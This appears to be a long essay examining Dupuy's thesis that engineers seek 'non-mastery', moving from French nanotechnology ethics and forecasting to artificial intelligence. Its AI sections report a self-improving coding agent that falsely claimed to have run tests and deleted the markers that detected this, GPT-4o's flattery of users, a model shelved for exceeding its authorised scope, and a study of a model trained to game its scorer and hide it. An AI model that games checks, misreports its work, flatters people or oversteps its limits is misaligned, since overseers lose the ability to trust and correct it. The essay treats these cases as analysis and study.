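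Finally, metaphysical effects are changes in the categories people use to make sense of the world. Dupuy and Roure believe that natural non-living things, living things and artefacts are merging. In 2020 American researchers built tiny moving bodies from the skin and heart cells of frogs, in shapes that a computer program had selected. One of the researchers said the bodies were neither traditional robots nor a known species of animal. The old words still describe the parts, since the cells were alive and the shape was designed, but people may disagree about what to call the whole.

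This list is a useful corrective to a balance sheet, but an official couldn't decide what to do from it alone. Dupuy and Roure don't say how to compare an effect on domination with an effect on knowledge, or when an effect is bad enough to justify a limit. They call the list a sketch and ask for public research on each kind of effect.

### What an official could recommend

Dupuy and Roure end with thirteen recommendations. The two that they consider most urgent for the French state are a permanent body to coordinate the ministries and an organisation that answers for carrying out the policy. Several of the others concern safety and ethics:

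- Health and safety agencies should work on preventing harm, starting with the classification of products.
- Regional industrial inspectors should monitor every site that handles nanoparticles.
- The national ethics committee should have the means to deal with nanotechnology.
- The big research organisations should set up centres to study its ethical and social implications.
- A European observatory should follow the effects of converging technologies on society.

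Other recommendations promote the field. The coordinating body is supposed to advance the convergence of nanotechnology with the other technologies. A new research network for nano, bio, info and cogno is meant to help French teams win European money, and schools should give pupils a better image of nanotechnology. None of the thirteen recommendations would stop or restrict any line of research. None deals with patents either, even though Dupuy and Roure warn earlier that unlimited patents in neuroscience could keep useful treatments from patients, and they think the public objects most to domination.

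Their view of the future makes this choice easier. They write that nanotechnology's development is inevitable, because only nanotechnology can get round the immense problems of climate, ageing, pollution and energy. This is a bad argument, since needing a solution doesn't guarantee that anybody will find one. In the next sentence they admit that the viability of nanotechnology depends on many uncertainties. Later they write that its future depends on how society reacts to predictions about it. That agrees with Dupuy, who denies technological determinism elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable".

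One way to reconcile the two is to say that nanotechnology in general will develop but that people can influence its direction. But then officials need to know which branches of the field they could refuse, and the recommendations don't name any.

Other advisers have had the same difficulty. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, observes that governments fund ethical research because they are told that everything will change, so the researchers look for freedom of choice in the face of "apparent inevitability". He discusses a solution proposed by Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment. In Grunwald's view, an observer may believe that the future is fixed, but people who take part in decisions have to assume that they can shape it, even if this later turns out to be an illusion.

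Dupuy's official position probably does not explain why the recommendations were so mild, because his practical advice had hardly changed since February, when he was writing alone. He had already dismissed a moratorium as naive, along with any national law or regulation in the short term. The best he could hope for was that impact studies and permanent monitoring would keep up with nanotechnology and, if possible, get ahead of it. His language did become milder in the official report, which softened his February claim that surprise would matter more to tomorrow's engineer than the specification.

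Official advisers could recommend more than permanent monitoring without calling for a worldwide moratorium. In July 2004, in a report for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering proposed a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. As independent academies, they were probably freer to propose this than civil servants would have been.

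### A forecast that stays true

The sixth recommendation is to provide money and staff to develop ongoing normative assessment. For Dupuy and Roure, this means that officials should revise their assessment and their policy immediately after each new discovery about the properties of matter at the nanoscale. Dupuy and Grinbaum propose a more ambitious version, which starts from the fact that a public prediction can alter what it predicts. They give examples such as forecasts of tomorrow's traffic, election results and inflation.

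Suppose a road agency has to announce what percentage of holiday drivers will take the motorway. Without an announcement, 80 per cent would take it. But drivers dislike crowds, so if the agency announces *x* per cent, only 80 − 0.6*x* per cent take it. If it announces 80 per cent, only 32 per cent do, and the forecast is badly wrong. The forecast is correct only if *x* = 80 − 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 50.

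Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Economists had studied public forecasts this way since 1954, when Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct forecast exists if people's response changes without jumps as the forecast changes. For a percentage, the true figure can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so if it changes without jumps, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range.

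When people's response to a forecast can jump abruptly, there may be no forecast that stays true once it is announced. For example, if every driver takes the motorway when a traffic agency forecasts that 50 per cent or fewer will, and none does when it forecasts more, then any forecast it announces will be false. The systems that worry Dupuy have tipping points, so his method may have no answer in some of the cases where he wants to use it.

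More than one forecast may come true because it is announced. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure, while a forecast that the bank is sound may come true because they leave their money there. Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore also ask for an image of the future "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to make people bring it about. They call the assessment normative partly because the assessors have to choose a future they think is good, as well as one that would still come about after being announced.

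Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue that people will judge today's decisions by what happens later. Someone who draws a ball from an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black should bet on black, and the bet was still sensible if the ball turns out white. They say that moral judgement works differently. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who was equally drunk but met nobody on the road. Philosophers call this moral luck. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that assessors must keep revising their norms as well as their forecasts. Many philosophers would reply that the two drivers are equally to blame and that only the damage differs. Either way, assessors have good reason to revise their norms, since values change.

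Dupuy and Grinbaum reject the usual tools for dealing with an uncertain future. A French law of 1995 defines the precautionary principle as the rule that scientific uncertainty must not delay effective, proportionate and affordable measures against serious and irreversible damage to the environment. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that nobody can make a measure proportionate to an unknown harm, and that people who don't know they are ignorant won't know that the principle applies. They also reject scenario planning, which treats time as a tree with many possible branches. In their alternative, "projected time", there is one future, and it forms a loop with people's expectations, each helping to determine the other. Projected time adds a metaphysical theory to the road agency's calculation, but the agency doesn't need the theory to do the calculation.

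Dupuy and Grinbaum also propose a pessimistic version, in which assessors look for an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to prompt them to prevent it. This forecast is meant to turn out false, which conflicts with the search for one that stays true. They answer that the catastrophe must keep a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in the future, and they deny that this weight is a probability. Their only example of the method in use is a remark by John Stevens, the head of London's police, in March 2004. He said that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through, but that his job was to make sure it didn't.

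In July 2005 bombers killed 52 people in London. Dupuy and Grinbaum had written that the catastrophe will not occur if people apply the method correctly. The bombing can't refute that, because anyone can say afterwards that people applied the method wrongly. Stevens probably meant only that an attack was very likely and that he would try to make it less so. Scientists' 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is a better example of what Dupuy and Grinbaum want, because a frightening and credible forecast led some researchers to give up the work. But those scientists didn't need to treat the catastrophe as already fixed in the future.

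Dupuy and Grinbaum say such forecasts are necessary because people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. They connect this with a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains ten red balls and ten black balls, and another contains twenty red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, even though they may choose the colour and so have no reason to expect worse odds from the second. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people without information avoid acting if they can. That may be true, but Ellsberg's subjects did act, and chose the urn they knew more about. Their choice shows a dislike of unknown odds, which could just as well make people cautious about a new technology as paralyse them.

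### Breuer's theorem

Dupuy and Grinbaum use Breuer's theorem to argue that ordinary forecasting can't work for technology. They say that, by this theorem, an observer inside the system it observes can never have full information about the system's state. They compare society to such an observer because it takes part in the development of technology. They conclude that one can "prove mathematically" that society can't know with certainty where technology will take it, or make any certain prediction about its own future. They devote one sentence to the theorem and cite no source for it.

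In 1995, Thomas Breuer published the result that no observer can distinguish by measurement all the present states of a system that contains the observer and something more. For example, a box with ten switches, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states. If three of those switches serve as a display for the state of the whole box, the display has only eight states, so many states of the box must look the same on it. A large enough instrument outside the box could tell them all apart.

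Dupuy and Grinbaum need a much stronger result than the theorem provides. An observer who can't distinguish every state may still predict whatever depends only on the differences he can see. Astronomers live inside the solar system and can't measure everything in it, including the atoms of their own brains, yet they predict eclipses centuries ahead. Society is less regular than the planets, but the theorem doesn't address that difference. Dupuy and Grinbaum also don't define the "state" of a society or say what counts as measuring it, which they would have to do to apply the theorem.

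If the theorem did rule out predicting society's future with certainty, it would also create a problem for ongoing normative assessment. The assessors would belong to the society whose future they were predicting, and they could never be sure that a forecast would stay true once they announced it. They could settle for a probable forecast, but then they would be doing the same thing as other forecasters.

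Karl Popper offers Dupuy a better argument. Popper pointed out that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because doing so would amount to making the discovery now. New knowledge changes history, so nobody can predict the whole course of history either. This supports a modest version of Dupuy's claim, that some consequences of research are bound to surprise everyone, but it doesn't rule out reliable forecasts about technology.

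### Remote possibilities and present problems

Ethicists who look so far ahead may also neglect present problems. Nordmann made this criticism in "If and Then", published in 2007 in the new journal *NanoEthics*. He describes how writers argue that if a certain technique ever became possible, then people would face certain moral questions. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the technique is hypothetical, but writers often end up treating it as something on its way and demanding an answer now.

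Nordmann takes immortality as an example. If doctors could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be as bad as murder. Somebody who forgets the "if" may accuse people of complicity in murder merely because they doubt that the research will succeed. Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thinks people shouldn't waste it on futures they have little reason to expect when existing technologies already raise problems.

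Dupuy and Roure report that an industrialist from the chemical company Atofina acknowledged in 2004 that nobody had clearly established the health risks of making and using carbon nanotubes. In 2008 a team in Edinburgh found that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and lesions like those from asbestos. A theory of self-organization or a view about designed children would not have helped to discover this.

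Dupuy had answered this kind of charge before Nordmann made it. In the 2006 article, he says that the guiding ideas of a technology have effects whether or not anyone builds it. People were already dreaming of the converging technologies, most of which did not yet exist. Dupuy draws on Hannah Arendt's comment on the launch of Sputnik in 1957. One American journalist had welcomed the launch as a step towards escape from imprisonment on Earth, and Arendt was struck that people had been dreaming of this for decades in science fiction. Dupuy infers that a dream changes the world both by leading people to build things that alter how they live and by directly altering how they see themselves. He concludes that ethicists should study the dream itself.

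This is a good answer for studies of what people believe and what follows from their beliefs, because a belief that people hold now is a present fact. Nordmann himself notes in the 2008 chapter that some people already curse their bodies because they were born too early for the improvements they imagine. But the answer does not cover Dupuy's predictions of what future engineers will do, which are forecasts and need the same evidence as any others. To show that a dream has effects, he also has to identify them. Government money is the easiest effect to trace, and his own report with Roure shows that most of the American money went to electronics and materials.

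Dupuy's theory of public forecasts gives Nordmann some support. If describing a future helps cause it, an ethicist who seriously discusses immortality makes it seem more likely and may attract money to it. Dupuy would probably reply that a warning is meant to have the opposite effect. Some do, but an author can't control which parts of a frightening prediction readers find attractive.

### The public debate of 2009 and 2010

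France tried to hold the discussion that Dupuy and Roure had wanted, but on a much larger scale. In 2009 the government asked the Commission nationale du débat public, an independent body that usually organised hearings on motorways and power lines, to run a national debate on nanotechnology. The commission planned 17 public meetings in 17 cities between October 2009 and February 2010.

Protesters shouted down speakers and disrupted many of the meetings. In Grenoble, a centre of French research on nanotechnology, they made discussion impossible, and the organisers had to abandon several other meetings. Towards the end of the public debate, the commission held some of the discussions behind closed doors and let the public follow online.

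The best-known opponents were a small group from Grenoble called Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose slogan was "to participate is to accept". They argued that the state had already decided to develop nanotechnology, and that it used consultations, sociologists and ethics committees to find out how to make the public put up with it. They had some evidence, since in May 2009, months before the first meeting, the government had announced Nano-INNOV, a €70 million programme to turn French research into products.

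The charge also fits parts of the 2004 report, which an activist could read as a plan for better public relations. In their conclusion, Dupuy and Roure say they want ethics to be the basis of a "reasonable and lasting" social consensus around nanotechnology. They suggest that a country might gain a competitive advantage by anticipating what society will tolerate. They also say that ongoing normative assessment is probably the key to long-term trust, and that companies left free to innovate must show they deserve trust if they want to help build a positive image of nanotechnology.

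Yet in February of the same year Dupuy had called it indecent for scientists to talk about "acceptability", a word he thought they had borrowed from advertising. In the official report, he and Roure also warn against denying risks because nobody has measured them, and say that if the public finds it has been deceived, it may not trust again for a generation. They evidently wanted to do more than reassure the public. But a discussion of limits is genuine only if it can end in refusal, and they had described the development of nanotechnology as inevitable and recommended no way for the public to refuse any part of it.

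The protesters also weakened their own case, because people who came to the meetings to object often couldn't speak either. The state did introduce one significant control. Since 2013, companies in France have had to register any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in quantities of at least 100 grams a year. Parliament had set the goal of creating such a register in August 2009, two months before the first meeting.

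## The claim applied to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence was among Dupuy's examples from the start. In 2004 Dupuy and Roure named genetic algorithms and distributed artificial intelligence among the fields whose engineers already counted surprise as success. They described no experiments, but one from 1996 illustrates their point. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He used a genetic algorithm to choose the settings of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip, and left out the clock that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step to see what would evolve without it. After several thousand generations, he had a working circuit that used fewer than 40 of the cells. A few of those cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit failed when he disabled them. Thompson had hoped for this kind of surprise.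 He then tried to find out how the circuit worked, and to evolve others that would tolerate a change of temperature.

Dupuy and Roure's list doesn't mention neural networks trained on large amounts of data, which now dominate the field. Dupuy has had no prominent part in the debate about them, so applying his claim to machine learning is largely left to others. His 2019 and 2021 books are about nuclear war and the Covid pandemic. The abstract of *Time and catastrophe*, an interview with him, describes him as the first chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority. Blaze Media, an American outlet, has reprinted part of his old essay on cybernetics for readers worried about today's technologists.

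In "Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence" (2018), Alexei Grinbaum argued that when a machine faces a moral conflict, its designers should have it choose at random, so that nobody treats the result as the machine's own moral judgement. Such a random choice would be non-mastery by design only in the way that a referee's coin toss is, and the designers wouldn't be trying to create anything new.

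After ChatGPT appeared, Grinbaum asked in *And the number became word* (2023) what behaviour "emerges statistically" in systems like it. He compared their effect on people to that of gods, oracles, angels and demons, and called this effect both illusory and real. Dupuy could have asked the question about emergence, but Grinbaum is more interested in the people who talk to the machines than in what the builders want.

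The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi say in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025) that nobody can judge how far artificial intelligence will go without understanding what its designers are aiming at. They don't cite Dupuy, but they end by asking whether the real threat is a handful of very powerful "apprentis sorciers" (sorcerer's apprentices) who will stay in the race no matter what. They blame hubris, so their apprentices are closer to Goethe's than to Dupuy's.

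### Programs that nobody wrote

Early researchers in artificial intelligence mostly tried to write down rules. Andler and Khamassi say this symbolic approach treats thought as a kind of logic, applied to something like sentences in an inner language. The rival approach, which took off in the mid-1980s, treats thought as more like perception. Engineers train a network of simple units on many examples, and the network learns to complete patterns in the most probable way.

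A network with a single adjustable number, or weight, can show how the training works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the weight *w*, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 6. Training starts with *w* = 1, so the network outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. The program then calculates the rate at which the squared error changes with *w*, which is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error. The program increases *w* by a small fraction of that amount, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, which gives *w* = 1.8 and an output of 3.6. The next step gives *w* = 2.28 and an output of 4.56. After more steps, *w* settles very close to 3.

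Anyone can see in advance that this weight will end up at 3. By contrast, a large language model has billions of weights or more. Engineers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection, then train it further on tasks with checkable answers and on ratings of its replies. They choose the objective, the data and the procedure, but nobody chooses the weights, and the engineers have to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Arthur Samuel supplied the list of features that his checkers program could weigh, whereas a modern network develops its own.

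In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He compared making them to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. The grower sets the conditions, but can't predict the exact structure that results and has trouble explaining it afterwards. Amodei thought people alarmed by this were right to be.

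Researchers at Anthropic had published a good example the month before. They traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features computed the approximate size of the sum, while another computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. Nobody had programmed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, which was not the method it had used.

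Trained neural networks are much better evidence for Dupuy than the DNA transistor. Engineers routinely make them without planning or understanding how they work, so the part of his argument about foresight holds. It is less clear that the engineers want this. If visual recognition has no short description, as von Neumann suspected, writing rules for it was hopeless, and training offered a way to get a working network without the description. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a trained network in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Other researchers took up the method because it worked, and most of them would surely have accepted a full explanation of the weights if somebody had offered one.

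### Surprise as part of the definition

Some researchers do reward novelty directly. Andler and Khamassi give the example of robots that must escape a large maze. The experimenter knows the exit is in the north but doesn't know the route. In each generation, a program keeps the robots that did best, mixes and mutates their settings, and tries again. If the route first runs far south and the experimenter scores the robots only by how close they get to the exit, the program will eliminate every robot that starts out correctly. The remedy is to add a bonus for any path that no robot has taken before, or that is unlike earlier paths. Robots that explore the south then survive long enough for their descendants to find the way out.

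In the maze, surprise serves a goal that the experimenter has set. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes further. Earlier researchers in artificial life had used "open-ended" for systems that keep developing new properties. The paper defines the term relative to an observer, who may be a person or a statistical model. A system is open-ended for that observer if it keeps producing things that are new to the observer and that the observer can learn from.

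In their notation, a system produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or games. An observer who has seen the first *t* of them tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The observer's error is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E stands for its expected value. The first condition is novelty:

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be something further on that is harder to predict than what has come so far. The second condition is learnability:

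for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

This means an observer who has seen more of the series always predicts a given artefact better than one who has seen less. A fair coin fails both conditions, because later tosses are no harder to predict than earlier ones and watching more tosses does not improve a person's predictions. A tune that repeats forever also fails, because a listener eventually knows it. A series of mathematics textbooks could meet both conditions for as long as each volume built on the earlier ones and went beyond them.

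Hughes and colleagues think that a language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended, because an observer who studied it long enough would stop being surprised. They consider AlphaGo open-ended, but only within go. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in ten thousand. Human players learned from such moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 and found that the professionals' decisions became better and more novel after programs surpassed them.

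With this definition, Dupuy no longer has to rely on Kevin Kelly. Working engineers at a leading laboratory included surprise in their definition of what they wanted to build, and called it essential. Their argument also resembles Dupuy's about making life.

But half of the definition concerns understanding, so a machine that baffled everybody wouldn't be open-ended for any human observer, however impressive its output. Hughes and colleagues want something closer to a good teacher than to a machine that nobody can stop. They also discuss the dangers of open-ended systems and ask researchers to work on safety at the same time.

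Learnability is a weaker protection than it sounds. Suppose the observer's expected error is *T* − *t*. It grows with *T* and shrinks as *t* grows, so both conditions hold, and the error on the next artefact is always 1. An error of *T*²/*t* also meets both conditions, but an observer who has seen 9 artefacts will then predict the tenth with an error of about 11, and one who has seen 99 will predict the hundredth with an error of about 101. If the artefacts were machines that this observer had to declare safe, the observer would learn something from every machine but judge each new one less accurately.

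The definition also leaves out how the system produces its artefacts. A program that prints designs and one that breaks into other people's computers to get design ideas could satisfy it equally well.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible for useful software. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests instead of proofs. They literally gave up foresight, letting each change happen and then measuring the result.

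The machine is a collection of coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus a program that gives it tools, instructions and a workflow. The researchers began with one simple agent. In each round, their program picked a parent from the collection, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. A language model read the records of the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the parent made in a copy of its own code. The researchers' program tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the collection if it could still edit code. Because poor agents stayed in the collection, a weak one could become the ancestor of a strong one, as in the maze.

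The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Better language models have since passed these scores without evolving anything, so the gain matters more than the level. The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, a record of earlier attempts, and a procedure for writing several solutions and choosing among them. A human programmer could have thought of any of these. Agents improved less in versions of the experiment without the collection of agents or without self-editing.

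Dupuy's phrase about creating something radically new "in its turn" fits this project well, because the agents make agents that make further agents. Yet the researchers kept much of the process under their control. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and recorded every agent's ancestry so that they could trace any change. The agents could edit only their own program, not the underlying language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

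One agent nevertheless found a way round its instructions. Some agents had been claiming to have run tests that they hadn't run, so the researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it to leave them alone. It went on making false claims, but nobody could now detect them automatically. The researchers discovered this by reading the records, and published it as a failure. The result resembles those in Frances Arnold's field, where researchers also get what they screen for.

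Zhang and colleagues celebrated one surprise, an agent that invented a better editing tool. They also reported one they plainly didn't want, an agent that disabled a check. The same process produced both agents by trying variations and keeping whatever raised the score.

### What the laboratories do with surprises

The companies that build the largest models have more at stake than the researchers who bred coding agents. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This supports Dupuy's claim, because a machine that improves the next generation of machines comes close to his idea of a creation that creates.

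OpenAI also said in September that it had already reached a first stage, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities". So the company wants results that it can't foresee, on questions that people have picked. Andler and Khamassi note that the first robots called "autonomous" could choose only their actions, while later ones could also choose intermediate goals, such as recharging a battery before practising chess. People fixed the final goal in both cases, which is why philosophers have objected to the word, since no chess robot is free to decide that it would rather watch than play. An intern with well-defined tasks is like these robots, because people fix its final goal too. A full researcher would have to choose many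 of its own intermediate goals and perhaps some of its questions, and OpenAI's definition of the intern doesn't specify how much choice people would then keep.

How a company reacts to conduct it didn't order is better evidence of what it wants. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. Within days people were posting examples of absurd flattery, in which the model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It explained that one training change, rewarding replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, had probably weakened the influence of the signal that held flattery in check. The usual tests had looked good. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had released it anyway.

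The model's flattery surprised OpenAI, which removed it, just as the makers of the synthetic genome removed their stray DNA. Both responses are hard to square with an engineer who feels successful only when his creation surprises him. The delay is more awkward for those who say that control is enough. OpenAI could withdraw the model and did so quickly, but it had already released the model to a huge public and discounted the one warning it had. Dupuy's remark about alarm signals that come too late describes this better than his remark about dispossession by design.

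The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI dropped the public release it had planned for October, according to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is the kind of out-of-controlness that Dupuy says engineers now aim at, but the engineers here treated it as a reason not to sell the product.

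The shelving has limits as evidence. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and customers might sue over it, so a company could hold it back without caring much about mastery as such. Shelving the release also left the model in existence, and OpenAI made the decision after training it. OpenAI could build an unruly model without wanting one if it wanted a very capable model and was unsure how it would behave, and it had been in that position before.

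Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, is stronger evidence against Dupuy, because nobody who prized not knowing would fund it. In a few small cases it has succeeded completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a kind of clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. They found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with formulas from school trigonometry. They could then predict what would happen if they removed parts of the calculation. They came to understand the method about as well as if a person had designed it, although nobody had.

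Nobody has explained a large language model so completely, but researchers can sometimes find what they need without a full explanation. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They asked four teams, who didn't know what the model had been trained to do, to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

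Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He was also running a company that built them, and he described a race between understanding the models and making them more powerful. Amodei accepted this ignorance by continuing to build the models, as Dupuy could point out, but he was not aiming at it. Bill Joy's explanation fits Amodei better, since each company expects its competitors to go ahead if it stops.

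### New results and ungoverned conduct

Dupuy's word "non-mastery" covers both results nobody has thought of and machine actions nobody has allowed, but an engineer can want the first without the second. This difference matters more for artificial intelligence than for brewing or enzymes, because a program that looks for new results may also be able to act.

In some work, engineers can give up foresight of the answer and almost nothing else, as Samuel did with checkers and DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to score each version. It found a new way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs 49. The system only had to write code for the evaluator to run, and any mathematician can check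 the result by working through the algebra.

This is possible when people can check the result without trusting the process that led to it, and when the search takes place where a bad attempt does no damage. Much of the work people want from an automated researcher meets neither condition. The researcher would have to run long experiments on expensive computers, install software, read other people's websites and perhaps order materials. A mistaken theory of a disease may look plausible for years, and an experiment can do damage before anyone has read the results.

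The more freedom a system has to act, the more likely its unexpected solutions are to be unwelcome. Andler and Khamassi imagine a roboticist who rewards a robot for moving an object as fast as possible. The robot throws the object, which breaks. The roboticist then has to add rules that people who grew up in society follow without thinking, such as not hitting others and not unplugging the computers. He can't list them all because he doesn't know what the robot will try, which was the point of letting it search. Andler and Khamassi report that researchers who let robots explore freely now call this the problem of balancing autonomy and alignment, where alignment means acting in accordance with human values.

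This seems to favour Dupuy, because a machine designed to surprise people will also do some things they can't control, whether or not anybody wants that. But a rule can stop a new trick without anticipating it. A robot behind a fence can't throw anything at a visitor, whatever it discovers about throwing, and an agent without a password can't use the account, however ingenious its reason. Von Neumann made the same point when he said that a designer has to foresee errors only "generically". Andler and Khamassi hope for systems with some built-in rules that the machine can't modify. The agent that deleted the markers shows why that matters, since it had been instructed not to touch them but was still able to.

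Universities have long done something similar with human scientists, hiring them in the hope of discoveries that no committee could have specified but requiring them to get permission before experimenting on patients. A chemist who follows the rules on solvents can still surprise her colleagues. It is therefore logically consistent to want both new results and governed conduct.

Chemists, however, work at a pace their colleagues can follow, and they mostly know what would horrify their employer. A company could run thousands of copies of an automated researcher day and night. If people had to approve every experiment, they would keep control, but the company would lose much of the speed it wanted. If they had to approve only the unusual ones, somebody would have to decide what counts as unusual, which is hard when the system's purpose is to do what nobody has done before. Each kind of experiment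 exempted from approval would save time, and managers could grant one exemption after another without any of them wanting a machine beyond their control.
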